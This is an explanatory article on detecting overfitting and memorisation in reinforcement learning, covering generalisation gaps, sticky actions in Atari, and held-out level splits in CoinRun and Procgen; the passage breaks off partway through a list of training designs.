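# Detecting overfitting in reinforcement learning: held-out environments, train-test splits and the lack of a standard protocol

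## What it means for a policy to memorise its environment

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives rewards, and changes its behaviour to receive more of them. Like all machine learning, reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting, which means that a program does well on the examples it learned from and badly on new examples of the same sort. The examples come from an environment, usually a simulated one, and for a long time researchers mostly tested programs in the same environment they had trained in. If a program gets a perfect score in the maze it trained in, it may have either learned how to get through mazes in general or memorised that particular maze.

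Researchers have proposed ways to distinguish memorisation from generalisation since at least 2009, mostly by testing the policy in environments it was not trained on, but they have not agreed on a standard method.

### Agents, levels and contexts

The *agent* is the learning program. At each step it receives an observation, such as a video game screen or the joint angles of a robot arm, and takes an action. The environment then produces a reward and the next observation. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action from what the agent observes, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. An *episode* is one run of the task from a starting state to an end, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode.

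Many environments come in a large number of versions. Procgen, a suite of small video games from OpenAI, builds its *levels* by algorithm, and a single number, the *level seed*, settles everything about the level that comes out. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure: train for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 level seeds, then measure the policy on the full range of them. (The word "seed" on its own causes endless confusion, because programmers also use random seeds to set a network's starting weights and to roll the dice inside an episode. Here the number behind a level always goes by its full name, level seed.)

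The *contextual Markov decision process*, or contextual MDP, formalises this idea. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. The contextual version adds a context, *c*, which the environment draws from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and keeps fixed throughout. The full state is a pair (s, c), and the transition rule gives probability zero to any step that would change *c*. In Procgen the context is the level seed. In other work it is a physical quantity. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses contexts such as gravity and friction, which change the transition rule but not the reward. In general, a context may alter the reward,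 the transition rule, the starting state and what the agent observes, but not the set of available actions. The agent may or may not observe the context directly.

Now pick two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. Write R(π, C) for the expected return of a policy π on a set C: draw a context from C (with the probabilities p(c) rescaled so that they sum to one within the set), run an episode, and average over many such draws. The aim is to find the policy with the highest

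R(π, C_test)

when the agent may interact only with levels from C_train, and only for a fixed number of steps. The policy gets no further training on the test levels, which is what "zero-shot" means in the survey's title. The *generalisation gap* is the difference

R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

In supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, the same quantity is test error minus training error. The terms are reversed because the aim is to minimise error.

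Nothing in these definitions requires the two sets to differ. If they are identical, both terms are the same number and the gap is zero for every policy whatsoever. Kirk and colleagues put this in a footnote, but I​t is the whole trouble with the older practice. Atari games and the simulated robots of the MuJoCo physics engine, on which much of deep reinforcement learning grew up, evaluate a policy on exactly the environment it trained in. An experimenter who works that way cannot observe a gap, however large the gap on new levels would be. (A gap of zero can also come from a policy that acts at random and fails everywhere, so how far to trust the number is a question of its own.)

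Some environments are random within a level, so the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. On a computer, this randomness also comes from a random seed, so the formalism could count each sequence of random outcomes as a separate context. Kirk and colleagues choose not to, because nobody controls this randomness in the real world. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, reason from the simulator instead. A simulator is a deterministic program whose only source of noise is the random seed, so the only way to separate training from test is to use different seeds. They argue that an agent trained for long enough on one fixed seed will encounter all the noise there is, which makes memorisation "inevitable".

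### A corridor with four turns

A made-up example shows what the gap measures. An agent moves along a corridor with four junctions, turning left or right at each. Four correct turns bring it to the goal and a return of 1, and a single wrong turn ends the episode with a return of 0. Each level has its own wall colour and its own sequence of correct turns, which the designer chose by flipping a coin four times. At every junction the agent observes the wall colour and which side the goal is on. It trains on ten levels.

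One policy that solves all ten training levels is a lookup table that stores a sequence of turns for each wall colour. For example, it goes left, left, right, left when the walls are red, and right, left, right, right when they are blue. Its mean return in training is 1.0. A new level has a wall colour that is missing from the table, so the policy's turns there are unrelated to the coin flips, and the chance that all four are correct is (½)⁴ = 1/16. Its generalisation gap is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94.

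Another policy ignores the walls and turns towards the goal. It scores 1.0 on both the ten training levels and new ones, so its generalisation gap is zero.

Both policies earn the same training return, so the return cannot distinguish them. The reward does not favour the better policy during training either, because the lookup table already collects every available reward. Which policy an agent learns depends on other factors, such as the form of the network, the learning algorithm and the number of levels to store. *Memorisation* is success that depends on having met these particular levels and does not carry over to new ones.

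Real agents behave like this too. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents in small grid mazes containing objects with positive or negative rewards. The maximum return in every maze was 2.1. In the simplest type of maze, their best agents with convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) reached that maximum in training whether they trained on ten mazes or 10,000. On new mazes, the agents trained on 10,000 still scored 2.1, while those trained on ten scored −0.1.

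A policy can also begin to memorise after first learning something that generalises. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained a simulated arm on a single level to throw an object into the correct one of five boxes. Early on, the policy found a simple strategy that also helped a little on the test levels. With more training, it overfitted to its training level and its test performance fell.

### Two kinds of memoriser

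The lookup table for the corridor can take two forms, and they need separate names because some tests expose one and miss the other.

An *open-loop memoriser* stores a sequence of actions and replays it without using what it observes along the way. It has to observe the wall colour once in the corridor to select the right sequence, but it needs no observations in a game with a single level and no randomness.

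A *level-recognising memoriser* stores an action for each situation in each level it has encountered, such as turning right at the third junction between red walls. It uses the observation at every step, but it does no better than the open-loop memoriser when the walls are a new colour.

Suppose the floor is slippery and the agent's second turn fails, so it is still at the second junction when it acts for the third time. The open-loop memoriser then makes its third turn at the second junction and stays out of step for the rest of the episode. The level-recognising memoriser makes the correct turn for its location and reaches the goal. A disturbance inside a familiar level can therefore reveal that the first policy has memorised, while the second still looks competent, even though both score 1/16 on a new level.

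Brute, a search algorithm for Atari games, is a pure open-loop memoriser. It searches for high-scoring sequences of actions and ignores the screen. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues recall that Brute once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. This was possible because the Atari games, as researchers then ran them, had no randomness, so the same actions always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a critique of how the field used those games, distinguishes "brittle" open-loop solutions from robust closed-loop ones, in which the policy responds to what it observes. This distinction is useful, but it differs from the one between memorising and generalising, because a policy that recognises each level and has memorised what to do there is also closed-loop.

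The best evidence that neural networks can memorise by recognising individual levels comes from another grid-maze experiment. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half. The level seed determined the flips, so a given maze had the same rewards every time the agent returned to it, but no rule connected an object's appearance with its value across mazes. An agent could do well only by storing which objects were good in each maze. With 1,000 such mazes, the best agents averaged 2.0 out of 2.1 in training, and with 10,000 they still averaged 1.2, where an untrained agent would typically score below zero. On new mazes they scored about −0.1. These were ordinary policies that computed each action from the current state, and they could store a thousand arbitrary mazes. That is a good reason not to assume that a network trained on a few hundred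 levels lacked the capacity to memorise them and so must have learned the general rule.

### Why supervised learning had a test set and reinforcement learning did not

Researchers in supervised learning have long held back some data for evaluation. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of how benchmarks support scientific claims, Bill Highleyman had set out many of the principles by 1959 in a doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, later had the money and authority to make shared tasks the norm. The study lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a fixed division into training and evaluation data, a metric and a public leaderboard.

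Supervised learning came to split data into training and test sets because examples are limited. A flexible enough model could memorise a finite set of examples, so an unbiased estimate of its performance on new examples has to come from examples it was not trained on.

Reinforcement learning seemed not to need a train-test split. The agent's own actions determine what data it gets, so there is no fixed dataset to divide, and the experimenter usually has a simulator that can generate new experience. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues made this argument in 2011 in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, writing that evaluators don't need cross-validation or anything like it because they can use new data each time.

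The standard problem in reinforcement learning theory likewise has no separate test stage. An agent keeps learning in one environment and tries to collect as much reward as it can. In that setting, "generalisation" meant coping with unfamiliar states of the same environment, and an agent that learned its environment thoroughly was solving the problem as the theory defined it.

Irpan (2018), in an essay on the failings of deep reinforcement learning, repeated the joke that it is the only part of machine learning where it is "socially acceptable to train on the test set". His own view was more balanced. He wrote that overfitting to one environment is fine if the policy only has to perform well there, but becomes a problem when it has to work anywhere else.

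A policy can memorise its environment even with unlimited training data, because a simulator can generate a billion steps from a single level. The relevant quantity for detecting memorisation is therefore the number of different levels, which was often one in the classic benchmarks.

### What exactly is overfitted, and to what

Whiteson and colleagues still offer the clearest distinctions between forms of overfitting. They start from the *target distribution*, the range of conditions an experiment is supposed to tell us about. Readers of a paper on a toy control problem, for example, want to learn about more than that problem. *Evaluation overfitting* is their umbrella term for several forms of doing well in the evaluation without doing well on the target distribution.

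*Data overfitting* is the familiar kind, in which the learned function, whether a classifier or a policy, fits a sample of data so closely that it fails on other data from the same source. Whiteson and colleagues thought reinforcement learning researchers could mostly disregard it. The maze experiments suggest otherwise, at least for deep networks. If each level counts as a data point, an agent trained on ten levels overfits as badly as any classifier.

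In *environment overfitting*, the learning algorithm itself fails to carry over to other environments. Designers choose how the algorithm represents the state, what values it starts from and how fast it learns. With a simulator, they can adjust these choices until the algorithm excels in the one environment used to evaluate it, and by then its settings already contain much of what it was supposed to learn. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (2009), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, gives an extreme example using Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Researchers have long known the optimal policy, so a "learning algorithm" could use it from the first episode and never change it. No competitor could beat this algorithm on Mountain Car, but it cannot learn anything and would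 fail on almost any other task.

No one would submit that algorithm in earnest, but a well-meaning researcher can gradually move some way towards it through ordinary tuning without noticing. Whiteson and colleagues therefore design their evaluations for a self-interested designer who wants only the best score. They say they don't think real designers are like that, but if an evaluation works even for such a designer, honest designers don't have to worry about their own bias.

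Their remedy is to score algorithms on many environments drawn from a distribution, but this allows *uncertainty overfitting*. Suppose the task is to hover a helicopter in wind that differs from trial to trial. The organisers know only roughly what winds are typical, so the distribution they publish only approximates the target. A designer who knows the published distribution can build an agent that performs very well in those winds but poorly in real ones. Hiding the distribution from designers guards against this but has a practical drawback.

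The last distinction, between *fitting* and *overfitting*, allows for cases where specialising is the right thing to do. Whiteson and colleagues define fitting as tailoring an algorithm to the target distribution at the expense of performance outside it, which they consider always desirable. Overfitting is tailoring the algorithm to the evaluation at the expense of performance on the target distribution. The same distinction applies to policies. If the agent will only ever enter the ten coloured corridors, the lookup table is a perfectly good solution, and its score of 1/16 elsewhere doesn't matter. It is a case of overfitting if someone presents the score of 1.0 as evidence about corridors in general. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues make a related point about people, whose muscle memory is fast and useful but fails under small changes, such as reversing the steering on a bicycle.

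Whether a policy has overfitted depends on which environments it is meant to work in. The training environment alone does not reveal this, so someone has to specify the target environments before a test can determine whether the policy has overfitted. The target is seldom a single environment. Whiteson and colleagues observe that if it were, there would be no uncertainty about the environment for learning to reduce, and a planning method such as dynamic programming could be used instead.

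## Testing in the training environment with added randomness

Most of the debate about testing agents in their training environment concerned Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) gave researchers one interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games, which according to *OCAtari* (2023) have become the most common environments for evaluating reinforcement learning algorithms. The agent usually observes the screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions, and its return is the game score. Researchers normally train a new agent on each game and report its score in that same game.

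The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) came with a form of held-out set. Bellemare and colleagues chose their algorithms' settings on five training games, then ran the algorithms on the remaining games with those settings fixed. This guards against environment overfitting, because nobody tuned the algorithms to the test games, but not against memorisation, because the agent still trains on each test game and is scored on that same game.

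### The case for one environment

The simplest defence of testing in the training environment is that the environment is the task. Someone who wants a program that plays Space Invaders can judge it by its score at Space Invaders. This view fits the standard theory of reinforcement learning, which has no separate test stage.

Another defence of testing in the training environment is that researchers want to measure learning, and a test of the finished policy leaves out most of it. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues say that a traditional goal of the field is for agents to "continually improve their performance as they obtain more data". They object to training an agent for a fixed period, freezing it and then scoring it, because an agent could play badly throughout training to gather information and play for a high score only at the end. They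 also object to reporting the best policy found during training. In the game Centipede, one of their algorithms reached a high score early and then collapsed, which its best score would hide. They propose averaging the scores from the last 100 or so episodes of training, "requiring an agent to perform well while it is learning".

Training on Atari also takes a lot of computing time. Agents are usually trained for 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at normal speed. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) put the computing time at about a week per game on one graphics processor, so more than a year for all 61 games. Few researchers can rerun every rival algorithm, so most compare against published scores, which stay comparable only while the environment and the test stay the same. The games also have the advantage of being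 made by an independent party, which Machado and colleagues say leaves them "free of experimenter's bias". That bias can enter when researchers write their own generator of new levels, because they have to decide what will vary.

These are good reasons to trust a score as a measure of how well an algorithm learns a given game only if the score is hard to get without learning to play. Some of the ALE's creators showed that it wasn't hard to get that way.

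### A console without dice

The Atari 2600 had no hardware source of randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that some programmers instead used a number generator that started from a fixed value in the cartridge and advanced once per frame, including on the title screen. Because human players take an unpredictable amount of time to start the game, the generator's value was unpredictable when play began. Other games drew their randomness from the player's actions.

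A program doesn't pause at the title screen, as a human player might. The ALE also contains code that removes leftover differences in timers and memory after a reset, so every episode begins in exactly the same state. From that state, the same actions always lead to the same screens and score.

Brute, the open-loop memoriser from the previous section, exploits this. Machado and colleagues describe it in enough detail to follow step by step:

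1. Brute keeps a tree of everything it has tried. The root is the start of the game, and each node stands for one exact history of actions and screens. In a deterministic game an action taken at a given node always has the same result, so one try is enough to learn it.
2. At each node, Brute stores a value for each action: the most reward it has so far collected from that point on after taking the action. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity.
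3. In each episode it starts at the root and follows the highest values, which means replaying its best game so far. Occasionally it takes a random action instead. The chance of this falls as it visits a node more often, so the search gradually shifts to later parts of the game.
4. If the random action leads somewhere new, all the actions there are tied at minus infinity. Every later history in that episode is new as well, and Brute breaks ties at random, so it plays randomly until the episode ends.
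5. When the episode ends, Brute works back along the path to the root. The new value of each action is the reward that followed it plus the highest value at the next node.

In symbols, for a history *h*, an action *a*, the reward *r* that follows and the resulting history *h′*, the last step is

q̂(h, a) = r + max_b q̂(h′, b).

Each stored value is a total that Brute can already reach, so it is a lower bound on the best possible total. If a random deviation leads to a higher score, Brute updates the values up to the root and follows the new path in the next episode.

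Brute can find good action sequences in a huge search space because most single actions in an Atari game hardly matter. In the experiments below, an episode could last up to five minutes, or 18,000 frames, with one of 18 actions chosen every five frames, for up to 3,600 choices. Brute can get a long way by keeping one decent playthrough and changing parts of it. After its early success on 45 of 55 games, Machado and colleagues compared it with two learning methods on the five original training games. Brute came out ahead on two of the five, although it never learns to respond to anything on the screen.

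### Where to put the randomness

Researchers have added randomness to the training environment in several ways to make it harder for an algorithm that overfits. Some methods vary the start of the episode, and others disturb play throughout.

With *no-op starts*, the agent does nothing for a random number of frames before it begins. With *human starts*, it begins from a position picked at random from a person's game. Both leave the rest of the episode deterministic. If there are 31 possible delays, an agent can memorise one action sequence for each, and Machado and colleagues report that methods like Brute still do well under either rule. No-op starts have no effect in Freeway. Human starts put the agent in very different situations, but someone has to choose the starting positions, and they change what a score means. For example, a full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points, which an agent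 that joins late cannot reach.

*Random frame skips*, which OpenAI's Gym software used, make each action last for a random number of frames. This disturbs the timing throughout the episode. However, the agent cannot react until the current action ends, and each new action still takes effect immediately, giving the agent perfect reflexes.

Another approach is to use a *stochastic policy*, one that sometimes acts at random. Many Atari agents already did this to explore, commonly with a probability of 5% per choice. If the environment imposes the random actions instead, the designer has to decide whether to tell the agent about them, as Hausknecht and Stone point out. A random action can also be fatal, however good the policy is. In Q\*bert, for example, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life after one wrong hop at the edge.

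Hausknecht and Stone compared three kinds of noise on two agents, both neural networks produced by simulated evolution. The first had evolved in the deterministic games and was known to memorise action sequences. The second had evolved with a random action 0.5% of the time, which made it weaker but more tolerant of disturbance. The ideal noise would sharply lower the first agent's scores without affecting the second's. Across 61 games, starting with up to 499 no-ops changed the first agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero anyway, but also greatly lowered the second agent's scores. Random actions disrupted the first agent even at a rate of 0.5%. Repeating the previous action at random disrupted the first agent just as effectively and had very little effect on the second.

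Their results for no-op starts look better than Brute's record would suggest. This is probably because the memorising agent evolved without delayed starts and encountered them only in the test, whereas Brute can keep learning while the starts vary.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues turned the random repeats into a standard, which they called *sticky actions*. At every frame the environment executes

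- the action the agent has just chosen, with probability 1 − ς;
- the action it executed on the previous frame, with probability ς.

They set ς to 0.25. The agent's new action takes effect immediately with probability 0.75, one frame late with probability 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, and *k* frames late with probability ς^k(1 − ς). (The paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped, which contradicts its own rule.) The average delay is a third of a frame, at 60 frames per second. An agent that watches the screen can usually cope with this. It can also switch actions, for instance by releasing the joystick in Q\*bert before a repeated move carries it over the edge.

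For an agent reciting a script it is a different matter. Take a sequence of 100 moves, each different from the one before. The first has no earlier move to repeat, so there are 99 chances for something to stick, and the sequence survives untouched with probability

0.75^99 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻¹³,

or about 4 in 10 trillion. On average about 25 of the moves arrive late. Memorising the variations doesn't help much either, because even counting each move only as on time or late gives 2^99 patterns, about 6 × 10²⁹.

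The calculation assumes that every action differs from the one before. Repeating an action that the agent was going to repeat anyway changes nothing, so a script with only ten changes of action runs unaltered with probability 0.75^10, about 6%, and one that holds a single action throughout is unaffected. A delayed action may also do no harm. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much sticky actions hurt performance in practice.

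Machado and colleagues trained Brute and two learning methods, DQN and Sarsa(λ), on five games, with and without sticky actions. DQN, the deep Q-network, is the neural network method that first reached human-level scores on a large share of Atari games. Sarsa(λ) is an older learning rule, here combined with hand-designed visual features. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and its score is the average of its last 100 training episodes.

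| Game | Brute, without → with | Sarsa(λ), without → with | DQN, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, the two games it had won. DQN never lost more than 11%. Machado and colleagues reasonably conclude that only Brute's score fell substantially, although Sarsa(λ) lost 18% and 19% in the same two games. The scores are averages over 24 training runs for Brute and Sarsa(λ) but only five for DQN, which takes more compute to train.

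This is good evidence that sticky actions defeat a search for fixed action sequences. It is weaker evidence about what DQN had learned without them, because the two numbers in each cell belong to different policies. The first policy never encountered sticky actions, while the second trained with them and may have learned to cope. To find out whether a particular policy is replaying a fixed sequence, one has to train it without noise and then test it with noise, as Hausknecht and Stone did. This test can still miss a policy that recognises levels and has memorised what to do in each, as maze experiments described later confirm.

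### What the field adopted

Sticky actions were one item in a longer list. Machado and colleagues also recommended:

- ending an episode only when the game is over, instead of whenever the player loses a life, which is game-specific information;
- giving the agent all 18 actions, including those that do nothing in the current game;
- counting training data in frames, because better players have longer episodes and so get more data from the same number of them;
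- choosing settings on the training games only, as the original ALE experiments had done and many later papers had not;
- reporting training scores at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

The new version of the ALE supported sticky actions. It also supported alternative game modes and difficulties, which researchers later used as a separate test of generalisation.

Researchers adopted the recommendations only partly. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) released a set of standard agents from Google with sticky actions on by default. Practice had changed little until then. According to the paper's comparison of published settings, DQN and its successors C51, Rainbow and IQN had all trained without sticky actions and ended training episodes at the loss of a life. Dopamine followed the recommendations on both points but kept the reduced set of actions, because Gym supplied it.

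Castro and colleagues found that sticky actions usually lowered scores, though Rainbow seemed to improve in Space Invaders. In the games they plotted, Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN with or without sticky actions. Changing all the settings together had larger effects. In Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, while IQN led under the new ones. The ranking of algorithms can therefore depend on the protocol, and old scores may not be comparable with new ones. They also found almost no difference between scores during training and scores in separate evaluation episodes, and concluded that training curves are enough. That is reasonable for tracking an agent's progress, but it doesn't test for memorisation, because both sets of episodes take place in the same game.

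Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, a leading agent, under the guidelines, with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lives. Its median score, as a percentage of the human world record, fell from the 4.20% implied by the published scores to 2.61%. This drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as Rainbow's 1.8-point lead over DQN when both trained under the same rules, a lead that reflects several years of algorithmic progress. The experiment did not separate the effect of sticky actions from that of the other changes, and most games had a single training run.

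Toromanoff and colleagues also found that Machado and colleagues had not standardised the maximum length of an episode. Machado and colleagues stopped play after five minutes, while most recent papers allowed thirty. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the longer limit alone multiplies the score by about six. Toromanoff and colleagues' protocol, SABER, keeps the repeat probability of 0.25 but removes the time limit, and ends an episode early only if the agent goes five minutes without a reward.

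SABER applies the same rules in training and testing. Go-Explore, an algorithm that achieved record scores on the very hard game Montezuma's Revenge, trained without the randomness, and its creators argued for separate benchmarks with and without noise in training. Toromanoff and colleagues preferred identical conditions, which they considered closer to realistic tasks. The disagreement is about what a simulator is for. Exploiting its determinism during training is legitimate if the simulator is only a tool for producing a policy and the finished policy can handle a noisy test. But if the training environment represents the world in which an agent has to learn, an algorithm that needs perfect repeatability fails regardless of how its policy performs in the test.

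## Holding out levels from the same generator

Sticky actions change what happens within an episode, but the agent still trains and tests on the same levels. Many reinforcement learning researchers now hold back some levels for testing, as researchers in supervised learning do with data. If the training and test levels come from the same generator, the test is a *same-distribution test*.

### Why split the levels

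In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) argued for testing on held-out levels, using CoinRun, a video game they built at OpenAI for the purpose. They thought that testing in the training environment had led researchers to neglect useful methods. Deep reinforcement learning researchers seldom used *regularisation*, the many techniques for reducing overfitting in supervised learning, presumably because these bring no visible benefit when agents are tested in the environment they trained in.

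Suppose an experimenter randomly draws 500 levels for training and another 500 for testing from the same generator. An untrained policy should score about the same on both sets, so if the trained policy scores much higher on the training levels, the cause must be that it trained on them. Unlike sticky actions, this test detects memorisation by policies that recognise individual levels, as well as by open-loop policies, which replay actions without using observations.

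The method needs many levels. In 2018 Nichol and colleagues divided the levels of the commercial game *Sonic the Hedgehog* into a training set and a test set. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents struggled to generalise from the few training levels available, and that progress was hard to measure. The Sonic test also wasn't zero-shot, since agents could train for another million steps on the test levels. A generator removes the shortage of levels. CoinRun, for example, has 2³² possible level seeds, or about 4.3 billion.

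### The procedure

The full experiment goes like this:

1. Choose a pool size *N* and draw *N* level seeds at random.
2. Train an agent on those levels only, picking one at random for each episode. Use the same total number of training steps whatever the value of *N*.
3. Freeze the policy so that it learns nothing more.
4. Measure its mean return on levels from the pool, then on levels from unused level seeds.
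5. Repeat with new pools and new training runs.
6. Repeat for other values of *N*, and plot both mean returns against *N*.

The distance between the two curves is the generalisation gap. It should shrink as the pool grows, and the pool size at which the curves meet is roughly the number of levels that agent needs.

In Procgen, the suite of games that grew out of CoinRun, two settings in the code define the split. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual values, which give 200 training levels starting at level 0 and an unlimited number of test levels starting at level 200. This satisfies the requirement in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the training and test contexts do not overlap, C_train ∩ C_test = ∅. Other researchers test on the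 full range, including the training levels, but this makes no practical difference because only a few hundred of the billions of levels were used in training.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent controls a character who starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin that is always at the far right. Along the way are chasms, saws and moving enemies, all of them deadly. The coin is the only source of reward, so the mean return translates directly into the percentage of levels solved. Cobbe and colleagues kept the game easy enough for their algorithms to learn a near-optimal policy, given enough levels and training, so a low score on held-out levels can't be explained by the game being too hard.

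They trained nine agents, eight on pools of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on an unlimited supply. Each trained for 256 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. Each score is an average over 10,000 episodes, and they ran the whole experiment five times, drawing new pools each time. They did all of this with both the three-layer convolutional network used by the early Atari agents and the 15-layer IMPALA network. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, with gaps calculated before rounding.

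| Levels in pool | Three-layer: training | Held-out | Gap | IMPALA: training | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
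| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe the three-layer network's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The first claim is plainly right, but the second is based on a gap of 1.7 points. The agent with unlimited levels has a gap of 0.8 points, although it trained on about two million different levels and had almost no chance to memorise any. Better evidence for the second claim is that the agent with 16,000 levels solved 87.6% of new ones, against 90.0% for the agent with unlimited levels.

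Agents trained on only 100 CoinRun levels solved two thirds of new levels. They had evidently learned something general, but less than one might infer from their success rate. In the version of CoinRun later included in Procgen, even a policy trained with blank observations collects half the maximum return.

An agent with a smaller pool of levels also repeats each one more often. The agent with unlimited levels played about two million episodes. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels would play each about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels would play each about 125 times. The experiment shows whether more levels help for the same amount of training, but it can't separate the benefit of variety from the harm of repetition.

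Agents needed quite different numbers of training levels to close the gap between training and test performance in two further environments, so there is no general answer to how many levels are enough. In RandomMazes, the agent has to find its way through a maze while seeing only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, IMPALA agents with an added memory solved 99.2% of their training mazes and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed fully only at 128,000 mazes. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with many coins scattered over larger levels, similar agents had almost no gap at 6,400 levels.

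### What the network and regularisation changed

Larger networks did better on new CoinRun levels, even though they can memorise more. After training on 500 levels, IMPALA solved 80% of new ones, against 71% for the three-layer network. A still larger version did better again, though Cobbe and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond that size. They say IMPALA was ahead for every training pool, but their numbers show no difference for the pool of 100 levels. A better network seems to need a minimum variety of training levels before it can generalise better.

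They then took four techniques from supervised learning and tested each on a fixed pool of 500 levels:

- *L2 regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, noticeably reduced the gap. A penalty of 10⁻⁴ worked best.
- *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped less, even though those agents trained for twice as long. The best rate was 10%.
- *Data augmentation* altered what the agent observed, by covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours. It raised the held-out score.
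- *Batch normalisation*, which rescales the signals between layers, gave a significant improvement.

Combining L2 regularisation, augmentation and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using one of them, so Cobbe and colleagues suggested that all three address similar causes of overfitting. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of the four regularisation methods. Researchers who tested only on the training levels would have had little reason to adopt these techniques, because a policy that already solves 99% of its training levels can barely improve on them.

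### Procgen

A single game is a narrow basis for conclusions about reinforcement learning, so in 2020 Cobbe and colleagues released Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. The others include a maze, a side-scrolling shooter, a heist with coloured keys and locks, and a game in which a fish grows by eating smaller fish. All use the same 15 actions and a 64-by-64-pixel screen, so researchers can train the same agent design on any of them. The generator determines each level's layout and artwork, and where and when objects appear. Cobbe and colleagues believe that over 99% of levels are solvable.

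Procgen has two standard settings for measuring generalisation:

| Setting | Training levels | Training steps | Graphics-processor time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 25 million | about 3 hours |
| Hard | 500 | 200 million | about 24 hours |

Both test on the full distribution of levels. To combine games with different scoring, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each game's return *R* to

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

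where R_min is roughly what a policy gets without using its observations and R_max is roughly the best attainable return, and then average over the games.

To find out how many levels each game needs, they trained agents in the hard setting on pools of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents strongly overfitted to small pools in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Running every pool size takes too much compute to do routinely, so the standard protocol fixes one. They chose 500 levels because agents begin to generalise near that point, so improvements to the algorithm can have a visible effect. With 500 levels, most games had a large gap. A few had a small one only because the agents did badly on the training levels too.

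In many Procgen games, the training score rose once the pool of training levels passed a certain size, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms. This was unexpected because in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit, so the training score falls. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which works as an unplanned curriculum. An agent with many levels can learn skills on the easy ones and use them on the hard ones, whereas a small pool may have few easy levels to start from. If that is right, a varied pool improves learning as well as making the test more reliable. However, agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels learned almost nothing that carried over to other levels.

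Larger networks helped here as well. Widening IMPALA to two and four times its usual number of channels improved held-out scores, while the three-layer Atari network almost completely failed to train.

### One level, a small pool, or nearly everything

When the level seed is the only thing an experimenter can control, the only real choice is how many levels to train on. Kirk and colleagues divide the options into three designs:

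- *One training level.* The agent trains on a single level and the test covers the whole range. In 2021 they knew of no benchmark of this kind that relied purely on level seeds, probably because the task is so hard.
- *A small pool.* The agent trains on a random sample small enough to overfit to. This is Procgen's design.
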